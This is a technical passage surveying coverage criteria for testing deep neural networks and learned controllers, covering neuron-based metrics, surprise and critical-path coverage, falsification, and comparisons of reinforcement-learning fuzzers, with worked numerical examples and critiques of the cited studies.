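Suppose b₂ ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data and k is 5, so each section is 2 wide. Five of the six tests fall in the first two sections, which gives b₂ a multisection score of 40%. In test B, b₂ output 12, which is above its training maximum, so the test covers the upper boundary region. No test can cover the lower region, because this neuron can't output less than zero. If the same is true of every neuron, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage avoids this problem by counting only the upper regions.

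DeepGauge also includes top-k coverage, which counts a neuron as covered once it has been among the k most active in its layer. Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and top-k coverage each require an engineer to choose a setting, t or k. This choice affects the score much as cell width does in a divided ODD.

### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues carried MC/DC over to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The items to cover are pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and it takes two tests to cover a pair. Since a neuron can switch on or off or merely change its value, there are four variants:

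| Variant | Earlier neuron | Later neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-Sign | switches, while the rest of its layer does not | switches | A and B: a₁ and b₁ both switch off |
| Value-Sign | changes value, and nothing in its layer switches | switches | C and D: a₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, b₃ switches off |
| Sign-Value | switches, while the rest of its layer does not | changes value without switching | B and E: a₁ switches on, b₂ falls from 12 to 2.1 |
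| Value-Value | changes value, and nothing in its layer switches | changes value without switching | C and F: a₃ falls from 1 to 0.4, b₃ from 8 to 2.7 |

The score is the share of pairs covered by at least one combination of two tests. The engineer decides how large a change in value must be to count. A sum of exactly zero counts as on.

In the Sign-Sign example, which comes from Sun and colleagues, a₁ did not cause the change in b₁, although they say that this variant provides evidence of an independent effect. If a₁ alone had switched off, b₁ would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The cause was a₂, which rose from 0 to 2 and enters b₁ with a weight of −7. Sign-Sign coverage treats a₂ as unchanged because it counts as on in both tests. MC/DC for ordinary code does not have this problem, because a true-or-false condition that stays true has not changed.

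These criteria require more tests than neuron coverage does. A layer of 100 neurons followed by another of 100 has 10,000 pairs, and a test set that covers all of them must also switch on every neuron in the second layer. Sun and colleagues generated the tests automatically. Once the choice of which neurons are on is fixed, linear equations relate the activations to the input, and a standard solver can search for the nearest second input that produces the required change.

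On ten small networks that classify handwritten digits, this method reached Sign-Sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial, meaning that the network classified two nearly identical images differently. That is a useful number of failures, but it does not show how much the coverage criterion contributed, because the solver searched for the nearest suitable image each time, and a search for nearby images is likely to find adversarial ones anyway.

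### Surprise and critical paths

Surprise coverage measures how far a test's activations are from those the training data produced. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions, both using the activations of one chosen layer. The likelihood-based version estimates how probable the test's activations are, given those of the training inputs in the class the network predicted. The distance-based version finds the nearest training input in that class, then divides the distance to it by the distance from that training input to its nearest neighbour in another class.

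For the distance-based version, suppose the small network's training data are A and B, from two different classes, and the network assigns D and F to A's class. In the second layer, A and B are 13.46 apart. D is 0.36 from A, so its surprise is 0.36/13.46, or 0.03. F is 3.08 from A, so its surprise is 3.08/13.46, or 0.23. To measure coverage, the engineer sets a lower and an upper limit on surprise, divides the range between them into sections and counts the sections that contain the surprise value of at least one test. With ten sections between 0 and 1, D and F fall in the first and the third, so coverage is 20%.

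Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, tried to count something closer to the paths through a program. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the network's score for the class it chose and trace it back layer by layer, working out how much each neuron contributed.
2. In each layer, keep the largest positive contributors until together they account for more than a set share of the score. These neurons form the critical path.
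3. Find the critical paths of the training inputs, group similar ones within each class and merge each group into a typical path.
4. Compare the path of each test with the typical paths for its class, layer by layer, and count how many different degrees of overlap the tests produce.

In the small network, let b₂ be the score for the chosen class. In test E the score is 2.1, of which a₁ contributed 0.9 and a₂ contributed 1.2. If the path must account for more than 80% of the score, or 1.68, it includes both neurons. In test D the whole score came from a₁. If the typical path consists of a₁ alone, D's path overlaps with it completely and E's by half, because only one of E's two neurons is on it. If the range of overlap is divided into four equal intervals, the two tests cover two of them, or 50%. A second version of the criterion also compares the activations along the path.

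Xie and colleagues checked that the critical neurons mattered by setting their outputs to zero, which changed between 89% and 100% of the predictions. Doing the same to all the other neurons changed at most 14%. This is good evidence when few neurons are counted as critical, as in a digit-reading network where they made up 9% of the total. With the setting that counted the most neurons as critical, they made up almost 99% of a network trained on larger photographs, and zeroing that many would change the predictions however the neurons were chosen.

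### What an engineer needs to compute the scores

| Criterion | From inside the network | From the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | activations | nothing |
| k-multisection and boundary coverage | activations | the range of each neuron |
| The four MC/DC variants | sums before negative values become zero; weights for generating tests | nothing |
| Surprise coverage | activations of one layer | activations and classes |
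| Critical-path coverage | activations and weights | critical paths |

None of this is available for a closed component from a supplier. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) gives that as one reason to look for measures that need only the test inputs.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, complicate the counting further. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has a separate activation for every token. The engineer has to decide whether a neuron counts as covered if it activates on just one token. If it does, adding any text to the end of a prompt can raise a typical language model's coverage score but not lower it. Neuron counts also leave out attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others.

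The main experiments on whether coverage predicts faults used image classifiers, steering networks and a speech recogniser. None of these was a transformer, so the results may not carry over to language models. Guo and colleagues list how well these methods generalise across tasks and models as one of the field's open challenges.

### A score that can fall as tests are added

Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage in 2023 to get rid of thresholds and sections. They set out eight requirements for a good criterion, among them that it should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, take account of correlations between neurons and need no settings. Their score is based on variance, which measures how widely a neuron's activations are spread, and on covariance, which measures whether two neurons tend to rise and fall together. For a layer of m neurons it is

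layer score = (1 ÷ m²) × (sum of the absolute covariances of all ordered pairs of neurons),

where a neuron paired with itself contributes its variance. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this variance-based score is not a coverage criterion, because it can fall when an engineer adds tests. Suppose two tests give a single neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5. The score falls even though the larger set includes both original tests and the added ones may be interesting boundary cases.

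Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and updated the score only when a test increased it. The result then depends on the order of the tests:

| Order and rule | After two tests | After four tests |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 first, counting every test | 100 | 62.5 |
| ±10 first, counting only increases | 100 | 100 |
| ±5 first, counting only increases | 25 | 62.5 |

To see whether this mattered in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks on two image collections. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 10.42% below the highest, depending on the network. The larger gaps were all on ImageNet, the more complex collection. A 10% difference with identical tests is large enough to reverse a comparison between two test sets.

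The score also has no maximum, so an engineer can't use it to judge what share of the work is done or when to stop. Because the score adds up the layers, it mostly reflects the last one, which contributed more than 89% of the total in every case. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations fill. They concede that the determinant would not fix the score's main flaws. Another practical drawback is that the determinant is zero for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are tests.

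The older criteria avoid the problem because they are crude. Once a test has entered a section, that section stays counted, and the order of the tests doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure with these properties may be possible, though it might be hard to compute and to interpret as a percentage.

### Test sets of equal size

Early experiments that seemed to link coverage to faults did not control for the size of the test set. Researchers added adversarial inputs, saw coverage rise, and concluded that the criterion responded to faulty behaviour. Chen and colleagues noticed that the test set had also grown, so they compared adding adversarial images with adding ordinary ones. Their original 5,000 images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary ones raised it to 64.50%.

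They then repeated the comparison with size held constant. For each of nine combinations of data and network, they drew 500 test sets that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They calculated the correlation between each coverage score and the share of adversarial inputs, on a scale from −1 to 1, and counted 0.4 or higher as at least moderate.

The criteria that count neurons or sections did badly. K-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least moderate strength in only one of 29 combinations of network and attack, and a negative one in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage was the best of the five tested in this group, with a positive correlation of that strength in five of the 29.

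Sign-Sign coverage was too slow to compute for the main study, so Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 200 test sets, one network and one attack. Test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower Sign-Sign coverage, with a correlation of −0.54. For the same network and attack, the five simpler criteria had correlations between −0.18 and 0.12. The Sign-Sign correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only one network and one attack, so it does not establish that the relationship is negative in general.

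Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine combinations. The correlation reached 0.99 for a steering network when the altered images had patches blocking part of the view, while k-multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.99 on the same test sets. But surprise coverage was sensitive to the upper limit the engineer chooses, beyond which an input counts as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to cut off roughly the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for a digit-reading network fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08.

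Coverage is a modest predictor of faults in conventional software too. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found a low to moderate correlation after controlling for the number of tests. The neuron-based criteria usually showed an even weaker correlation.

### Adversarial inputs and ordinary errors

An adversarial image has been altered to fool the network. A safety engineer may care more about ordinary images that the network gets wrong, such as one of a badly lit pedestrian. Chen and colleagues also drew test sets with no adversarial inputs and compared each set's coverage with its error rate. No coverage criterion, including surprise coverage, showed even a moderate correlation with the error rate for any of the nine combinations.

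This part of the study is weaker than it looks, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. One of the networks was right 98.68% of the time, so a random set of 1,000 images would contain about 13 errors, give or take four. Random sets from the same source also tend to have similar coverage. A correlation is hard to detect when neither quantity varies much, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens if an engineer tries to raise coverage.

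Xie and colleagues got a more favourable result for critical paths. They compared test sets of equal size that contained different numbers of natural errors, and their path-based score distinguished the sets. The error counts differed more than they usually would between random draws. Dola and colleagues' input distribution coverage, which does not use the network's neurons, had also tended to rise with the number of fault-revealing inputs. Both groups were testing their own criteria, so independent replications would be valuable.

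Kim and colleagues question whether a coverage score should rise with the share of adversarial inputs. A test set made up entirely of edge cases may reveal many faults but leave most normal conditions untested, so a sound coverage criterion could reasonably give it a low score. When Yuan and colleagues evaluated NeuraL Coverage, they assumed that adversarial test sets should score higher than the original test images, and that images with perturbations that did not change the network's answer should score lower. But when Kim and colleagues tested 101 deliberately faulty networks, the perturbed images exposed slightly more of them (46) than the original images did (44).

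This objection is convincing, though limited, so a correlation of −0.54 with adversarial inputs is not enough on its own to reject Sign-Sign coverage. But adversarial inputs were the developers' main evidence for these criteria, and without them there is little evidence that covering more neurons finds more faults.

### Counting failures or counting faults

Many failures can have the same cause. Suppose one set of 100 images produces 20 errors, all of them sandals misclassified as trainers, and another set produces five errors of five unrelated kinds. The first set produces four times as many failures, but the second probably reveals more faults. Which set a study rates as better therefore depends on whether it counts failures or faults.

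A network has no faulty line of code, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated the number of faults by grouping errors. They used a separate network, VGG-16, to extract visual features from each misclassified image, then added the correct class and the class the original network had chosen. They clustered the errors using this information and treated each cluster as one fault. For one digit-reading network, more than 9,000 errors formed 85 clusters. They tested the idea by retraining networks on 85% of the images in a cluster and checking whether accuracy improved on the rest.

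They then compared coverage with the diversity of the test images. Their best measure, geometric diversity, represents each image as a list of features and calculates the volume that the lists span. With two features and two images, that volume is an area. The feature lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a squared area of 1, whereas (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give only 0.01, because the two images are nearly the same. The calculation needs neither access to the network under test nor its answers.

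In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of images that the network got wrong. When the researchers instead counted each cluster of these images as one fault, geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults, but coverage still did not. This suggests that whether a measure correlates with faults can depend on how the faults are counted.

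The comparison somewhat favours diversity. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used features from VGG-16 both to measure diversity and to form the clusters, so a test set that spreads widely over those features will tend to reach more clusters almost automatically. The retraining check can support the idea that the faults in a cluster share a cause, but it does not remove this overlap. A fairer test would define the faults without using VGG-16. Even so, the result for coverage agrees with that of Chen and colleagues, who used different test sets and a different definition of failure.

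### Coverage, retraining and robustness

Developers improve a network by retraining it with new examples added to its training data. If coverage is useful, examples that raise it should produce a better network. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25, attacked each by three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack, which gave the other 75. They measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an image must change before the network's answer changes.

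On the same original test images, networks with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Only strong neuron activation coverage had a positive correlation with robustness, which was weak and appeared on one of the two image collections. This comparison is not very informative about tests, though, because it measures whether networks are better when the tests activate more of their neurons. Even in ordinary software, nobody would expect a program to have fewer bugs just because a given set of tests runs more of its lines.

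In the second, more relevant comparison, Dong and colleagues checked whether a larger increase in coverage from the adversarial images went with a larger gain in robustness after retraining. They found no positive relationship for any criterion, and a negative one for top-k coverage on one collection. They suggest that retraining may produce a rather different network, whereas fixing a bug leaves most of a program's code unchanged.

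Yang and colleagues studied the same question by repeating and extending an earlier study by Yan and colleagues. They used a tool called DeepHunter, which alters images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and keeps those that increase coverage. They retrained some networks on misclassified images that had increased coverage and others on misclassified images that had not. On all eleven measures of quality, the difference between the two groups of networks was too small to rule out chance. The smallest p-value was 0.079, so a modest benefit remains possible, but the study gives no reason to expect a large one.

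They also compared DeepHunter with two attacks that use gradients, which show how the network's error changes with each pixel. The gradient attacks caused significantly more misclassifications. However, networks retrained to resist those attacks did worse than before on DeepHunter's images, even when DeepHunter was limited to the kinds of change that gradients apply to. The two methods therefore seem to find different weaknesses, which counting all failures equally would not show.

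### Uses that do not depend on the percentage

Coverage can still guide a program that generates tests. The program starts with a few real images, alters them, keeps the altered images that produce new internal activity, and alters those again. It needs no labels to decide which images to keep, and it may find failures that a gradient attack misses. But in experiments by Yang and colleagues, images that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than images that did not, so the variety of alterations may matter more than the coverage score. An engineer can check this by running the generator for the same amount of time with and without coverage feedback.

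Surprise is probably more useful for scoring single inputs than as a coverage percentage. For one of the networks that Chen and colleagues studied, many adversarial images were clearly more surprising than ordinary ones, but their scores were so close together that they filled very few sections and coverage stayed low. An engineer with 100,000 unlabelled recordings and enough money to label 1,000 could sort them by surprise and start with the most surprising. Some of these will be irrelevant, such as a picture of an apple in a test of a traffic-sign reader, so a person needs to look at them before adding them to the tests.

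Sorting by surprise score would not have separated adversarial images from ordinary ones on a network trained to recognise many kinds of object in photographs, because their scores were close. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results on complex data to the network's lower accuracy. Both versions of surprise compare an input with training examples of the class the network predicted, so a wrong prediction can lead to a comparison with examples of the wrong class.

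## Covering a controller's behaviour over time

Most of those experiments used networks that process each input separately, so a mistake on one image had no effect on the next. In a closed loop, a controller's mistakes affect its later inputs. Suppose an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead, makes the car accelerate by 0.1 metres per second squared more than it should for 20 seconds. The car ends up 2 metres per second too fast and 20 metres too close. Each output was only slightly wrong, but the controller now has to respond to a gap and a closing speed that correct outputs would not have produced. Tests therefore have to cover trajectories, which are the sequences of situations and actions from the start of a run to its end.

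Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, use a similar cruise control to explain why engineers can't check the controller's outputs one by one. There are no known correct values to compare the outputs with, and a failure usually results from a series of outputs. The oracle therefore has to be a requirement on the whole run, for example that the distance to the car ahead never falls below 10 metres.

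### States, actions and sequences

A state describes the situation at one moment. The simplest criterion counts the states that the tests visit, and stricter ones count what the controller does there or what happens next. A small example shows how much each of them can miss. A warehouse robot travels clockwise round a one-way loop of six cells:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
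| D | E | F |

In each cell the robot can advance or wait. Cell C has a puddle and cell E is a steep ramp. The robot climbs the ramp if its wheels are dry but slides back if they are wet. Wet wheels take several moves to dry. One test runs from A through B and C to F, and the other runs from F through E and D to A. In both tests, the robot starts with dry wheels and waits one step in each cell before moving on.

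| What the criterion counts | Items in the example | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| States | six cells | 6 of 6 |
| State-action pairs | advancing and waiting in each cell | 12 of 12 |
| Transitions from one state to the next | six moves and six stays | 12 of 12 |
| Sequences of three cells, ignoring waits | ABC, BCF, CFE, FED, EDA, DAB | 4 of 6 |

Three of the scores are 100%, but the robot has never climbed the ramp with wet wheels. That requires the sequence CFE, which neither test contains because one ends at F and the other begins there. The two test procedures at Fermi 2 left a similar gap between them.

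State-action pairs and transitions differ when the same action can have several results. Advancing from E normally takes the robot to D, but with wet wheels it slides back to F. The list of 12 transitions omits this slide because the engineer who wrote it did not expect the slide. Engineers can add transitions as they observe them, for instance by learning an automaton from recorded behaviour, but they won't observe the slide until a test causes it.

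Counting sequences soon becomes impractical because four possible moves at each step give more than a million sequences of ten steps. Engineers can instead sort trajectories into classes, for example by the route taken, the closest approach to an obstacle or the way the run ended. They can also add the relevant history to the state, as VerticalCAS does with the previous advisory. If the state records whether the wheels are wet, the missing sequence becomes an ordinary missing state, "E with wet wheels". This works only if somebody already suspects that wet wheels matter.

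### Grouping states and measuring evenness

To count states that involve continuous speeds and distances, engineers divide the state space into cells, as they do with an ODD. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) evaluates its testing tool, *CureFuzz*, by dividing each dimension into 5, 10 or 100 bins. With 15 dimensions, even five bins per dimension give about 30 billion cells, so no practical number of tests could cover more than a tiny share.

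Scoring each dimension separately keeps the number manageable but hides gaps, as it did for VerticalCAS. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) shows what a shorter search can miss, because its researchers had already run every point of a grid. The search used 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid, and got a coverage score of 1 because it tested every level of every dimension. It found 181 of the 195 successful trials but missed two small regions where the controller occasionally succeeded. Missing successes is fairly harmless, but the search could miss a small region of failures in the same way.

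Some systems have no natural limit on the number of states. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents that work with text, groups the states and then calculates

state coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ),

where n is the number of different groups observed and λ is the number the engineer expects. If the tests reach 50 groups, the score is 63% when λ is 50 but only 22% when λ is 200. The score approaches 100% without reaching it, so it can show progress but not completion. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is more cautious about its own measure, calling it a pseudo-coverage for which more is better but which does not equal actual coverage.

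Discrepancy measures show how evenly the tests fill the space without dividing it into bins. In one dimension, scaled from 0 to 1, a common version is the largest difference between the length of any interval starting at 0 and the share of tests inside it. Tests at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a discrepancy of 0.6, because all of them lie in the first 0.4 of the range. Tests at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 have a discrepancy of 0.125. In more dimensions, boxes replace intervals. A low discrepancy rules out large empty boxes, but engineers usually calculate it for the starting conditions, and evenly spread starts can still lead to very similar trajectories.

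### Neurons that stay active

Neuron coverage can also take time into account. In *FalsifAI* (2022), Zhang, Lyu and colleagues proposed eight criteria for networks that control machines. Suppose a neuron's outputs, recorded once a second from 0 to 7 seconds, are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows six of the criteria applied to these outputs, with a window of three seconds and thresholds of 0.5 for the output and 0.4 for a change in output.

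| Criterion | What the neuron's output must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | exceed 0.5 at any moment | covered at 1 s |
| Timed | stay above 0.5 for the whole window | covered from 3 to 6 s |
| Positive differential | rise by more than 0.4 within the window | covered from 0 to 1 s |
| Negative differential | fall by more than 0.4 within the window | covered from 5 to 7 s |
| Monotonic increase | rise continuously for the whole window | covered from 2 to 5 s |
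| Monotonic decrease | fall continuously for the whole window | not covered |

The remaining two apply top-k coverage at a single moment and over the whole window. For the timed criterion, the formal condition is that some time t exists such that

output(t′) > h for every t′ from t to t + Δ,

where h is the threshold and Δ is the length of the window. The window should suit the machine. Lyu and colleagues note that a cruise control reacts over a few seconds, so a neuron that is active for a hundredth of a second probably has little effect on the car.

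They use slightly adapted versions of the criteria to locate faulty neurons. For each neuron, they count the passing and failing runs in which it was active. They ignore activity after a failure began, since the failure could have caused it. One of their scores divides the neuron's activity rate in failing runs by the sum of its rates in failing and passing runs. A neuron active in 80% of failing runs and 20% of passing runs scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. In tests on 3,504 systems with artificial faults, the method located faulty neurons better than random selection.

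### Searching for a violation

Falsification uses the requirement itself to guide the tests. It searches for a run that breaks the requirement, and it measures how close each run came with a number called robustness. For the cruise control,

robustness = the smallest value of (distance − 10 metres) during the run.

If the distance falls to 25 metres in one run and 14 in another, their robustness values are 15 and 4. The search then makes small changes to the second run, such as having the car ahead brake slightly earlier, and keeps those that lower the robustness. A negative value means the search has found a violation.

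This search can get stuck when every small change to a run increases the distance, even though a very different run would end in a collision. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) tried four falsification methods on systems with learned controllers and found that the methods failed on several of the systems and that no method was best on all of them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined falsification with their neuron criteria. An outer loop looks for inputs that increase coverage, and an inner loop starts from those inputs and lowers the robustness. They tested this method on three kinds of system with 18 neural-network controllers. *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) reports that it found violations significantly more often than two standard tools on six cruise-control models. It performed similarly to or better than a search guided by coverage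 of the input space. Exploring widely evidently helped, but looking inside the network helped less consistently. An engineer can also measure input coverage on a closed component.

*Signal Feature Coverage and Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) bases its coverage criteria on features of a system's signals. On five models built in Simulink, a common tool for designing control systems, tests based on these criteria detected faults better than falsification or adaptive random testing, which spreads its tests apart.

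In contrast, another tool, MDPFuzz, found more faults in most cases with its coverage guidance switched off. MDPFuzz tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many tests by altering earlier ones, and it originally favoured tests whose sequences of states looked new. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, 2025) compared the fuzzer with and without this guidance, repeating the original four case studies and adding three. The guidance takes computing time that could go into running more tests, so it has to improve the choice of tests enough to make up for that.

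### Five fuzzers and random testing

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran the broadest comparison of these tools. They gave five fuzzers and plain random testing 12 hours each on three simulated tasks, and repeated every experiment five times. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. CARLA is a detailed driving simulator in which each test sets the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. A "crash" includes some failures without impact, such as a car that doesn't get out of the valley in time.

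Among the fuzzers, CureFuzz favours situations that a prediction network rates as unfamiliar, while SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if its sequence of states resembles earlier ones. QDFuzz searches for failures with different behaviour. G-Model trains a generative model on normal tests and uses it to produce unusual ones. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because simpler methods had often beaten the original coverage guidance.

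A fuzzer can easily create tests that no controller could pass, such as a car that starts too close to an obstacle to stop. Kang and colleagues therefore ran each failing test with a second, independently trained controller, and counted the failure only if that controller completed the task. In 1,000 random tests, the second controllers never failed on the two simpler tasks and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA. Pei and colleagues had also compared networks, but to detect errors, while Kang and colleagues used the second controller only to show that a test could be passed. This check can undercount failures, because it discards any test that both controllers fail, even if a better controller could have passed it.

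| Method | Crashes in MountainCar | Crashes in BipedalWalker | Crashes in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, and random testing came second on the two simpler ones. Random testing did well partly because it is fast. In MountainCar it ran about 627,000 tests, 40% more than MDPFuzz, which made up for a lower crash rate per test. SeqDivFuzz ran only about 7,400 tests in BipedalWalker, compared with 445,000 for random testing, largely because its coverage calculations are slow. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in BipedalWalker in every repetition, the same as the number of starting inputs, which suggests that it dropped each input after its first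 crash.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes critical as tasks get harder, because QDFuzz overtook random testing in CARLA. The evidence for this is thin, since QDFuzz led by 38 crashes while the standard deviation between its five runs was about 133, and across all three tasks the two methods did not differ significantly. The evidence for MDPFuzz is stronger, with crashes in 15% of its CARLA tests against 7% for random testing, although its results also varied widely between runs.

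### Many crashes, few kinds of crash

Two crashes count as different in the study if they differ at all in starting input or trajectory, so thousands of nearly identical falls can all be "unique". To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by similar starting conditions and, separately, by similar trajectories. The table gives the average number of groups.

| Method | BipedalWalker, by start | BipedalWalker, by trajectory | CARLA, by start | CARLA, by trajectory |
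|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found 291 crashes, but their trajectories formed only two groups, while those of SeqDivFuzz's 77 crashes formed more than eight. Two is probably the lowest possible result, because the score used to choose the number of groups is undefined for a single group. Ranking the tools by number of crashes would therefore favour the one with the least variety in how the car failed.

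The two groupings also give different results. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes had the most varied starting conditions but no more variety in trajectory than the minimum, and QDFuzz's crashes showed the opposite pattern. Spacing the starting conditions evenly is therefore a poor substitute for checking the trajectories. In the examples Kang and colleagues examined, the robots in one trajectory group fell forwards at low speed, and those in another fell backwards after failing to recover their posture. The groups seem to reflect real differences in behaviour, though their number depends on the grouping method, much as cell coverage depends on bin width.

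Different fuzzers rarely found crashes from the same starting inputs, so running a second fuzzer may find more new crashes than running the first for longer.

Variety may also matter for repair. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot's controller on each tool's crashes and then ran all six methods again. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced the number of new crashes under every method, by 2% to 79.5%. After retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 47.8% more crashes than before. This was one controller on one task, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that a repair can look successful when tested with the tool that supplied the crashes and still make the controller worse in other situations.

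They also used the crashes to train safety monitors, which were 93% to 100% accurate, even on crashes from other tools. Each crash example covered the 25 steps before the crash, when the robot may already have been falling, so the accuracy figures don't measure how early the monitors would raise an alarm.

### Hard tests for well-trained controllers

When a controller rarely fails, an engineer may care most about how many tests it takes to find the first failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that gives early tests to the conditions an engineer guesses are hardest, such as a high initial speed for a spacecraft that has to land. Otherwise, it places each new test far from earlier ones. If the earlier tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next goes at or near 1, and the one after that near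 0.5.

The chosen controllers had failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure.

| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Method of Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Driving out of a valley | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

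The new method needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. MDPFuzz did badly on the pole because it is guided by rewards, and every successful run earned the same reward. It did best in the valley, where low rewards surrounded the failures. The engineers had expected the car to have most trouble starting from rest near the bottom of the valley, but the failures were some way to the right. For the humanoid, Lin and colleagues had to switch off the part of MDPFuzz that looks for new states, because that part needed about 553 seconds to analyse a single test.

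Plots of the tests also show that a high failure count can be misleading. The QD method, which Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz, found many failures in the pole task by altering tests that had already failed. But it missed a separate region of failures near the left edge of the track, and Lin and colleagues expect that more tests would have helped little. Lin and colleagues' own tests were the most evenly spread on all four tasks. Even so, the humanoid's starting position has 47 dimensions, and trying every combination of just two values per dimension would take about 140 trillion tests.

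### Tests that several controllers can share

A fuzzer's tests suit the controller it attacked, and developers usually train many versions. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, select tests that should be useful for any controller of the same system. They run each candidate test on several trained controllers and calculate

difficulty = (controllers that fail) ÷ (all controllers), or 0 if every controller fails.

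If four of five controllers fail a test, it scores 0.8, but if all five fail, it scores 0 because the test may be impossible to pass. To keep the tests varied, the method calculates two measures of the resulting trajectories, divides the possible values into cells and keeps only the hardest test in each cell. The filled cells also show which kinds of behaviour the test suite covers. In four simulated environments, these suites exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single controller.

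A shared suite lets an auditor compare versions on the same tests and notice when an update brings back an old weakness. However, the suite is biased towards weaknesses that are common among the controllers used to select its tests, so a new controller with an unusual fault could pass. Developers still need to search for failures in the version they intend to use.

### Differences between the simulator and the real system

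Almost all of these trajectories come from simulators, and a simulator's errors can accumulate just as a controller's do. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the real car brakes at only 7.2. From 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 25 metres and the real one in 27.8. A run that ends 2 metres short of an obstacle in the simulator would therefore end in a collision on the road. In falsification, a small positive robustness counts as a pass only if it exceeds the simulator's likely error.

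Engineers can vary the simulator to see which results depend on its settings. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can change gravity or the mass of a cart, or feed the controller false sensor readings. Such changes can also provide a partial oracle. Engineers may not know the exact thrust a spacecraft needs at each moment, but they can check that the controller uses more thrust when gravity doubles. Varying the settings does not help with conditions the simulator leaves out, such as a puddle in the warehouse.

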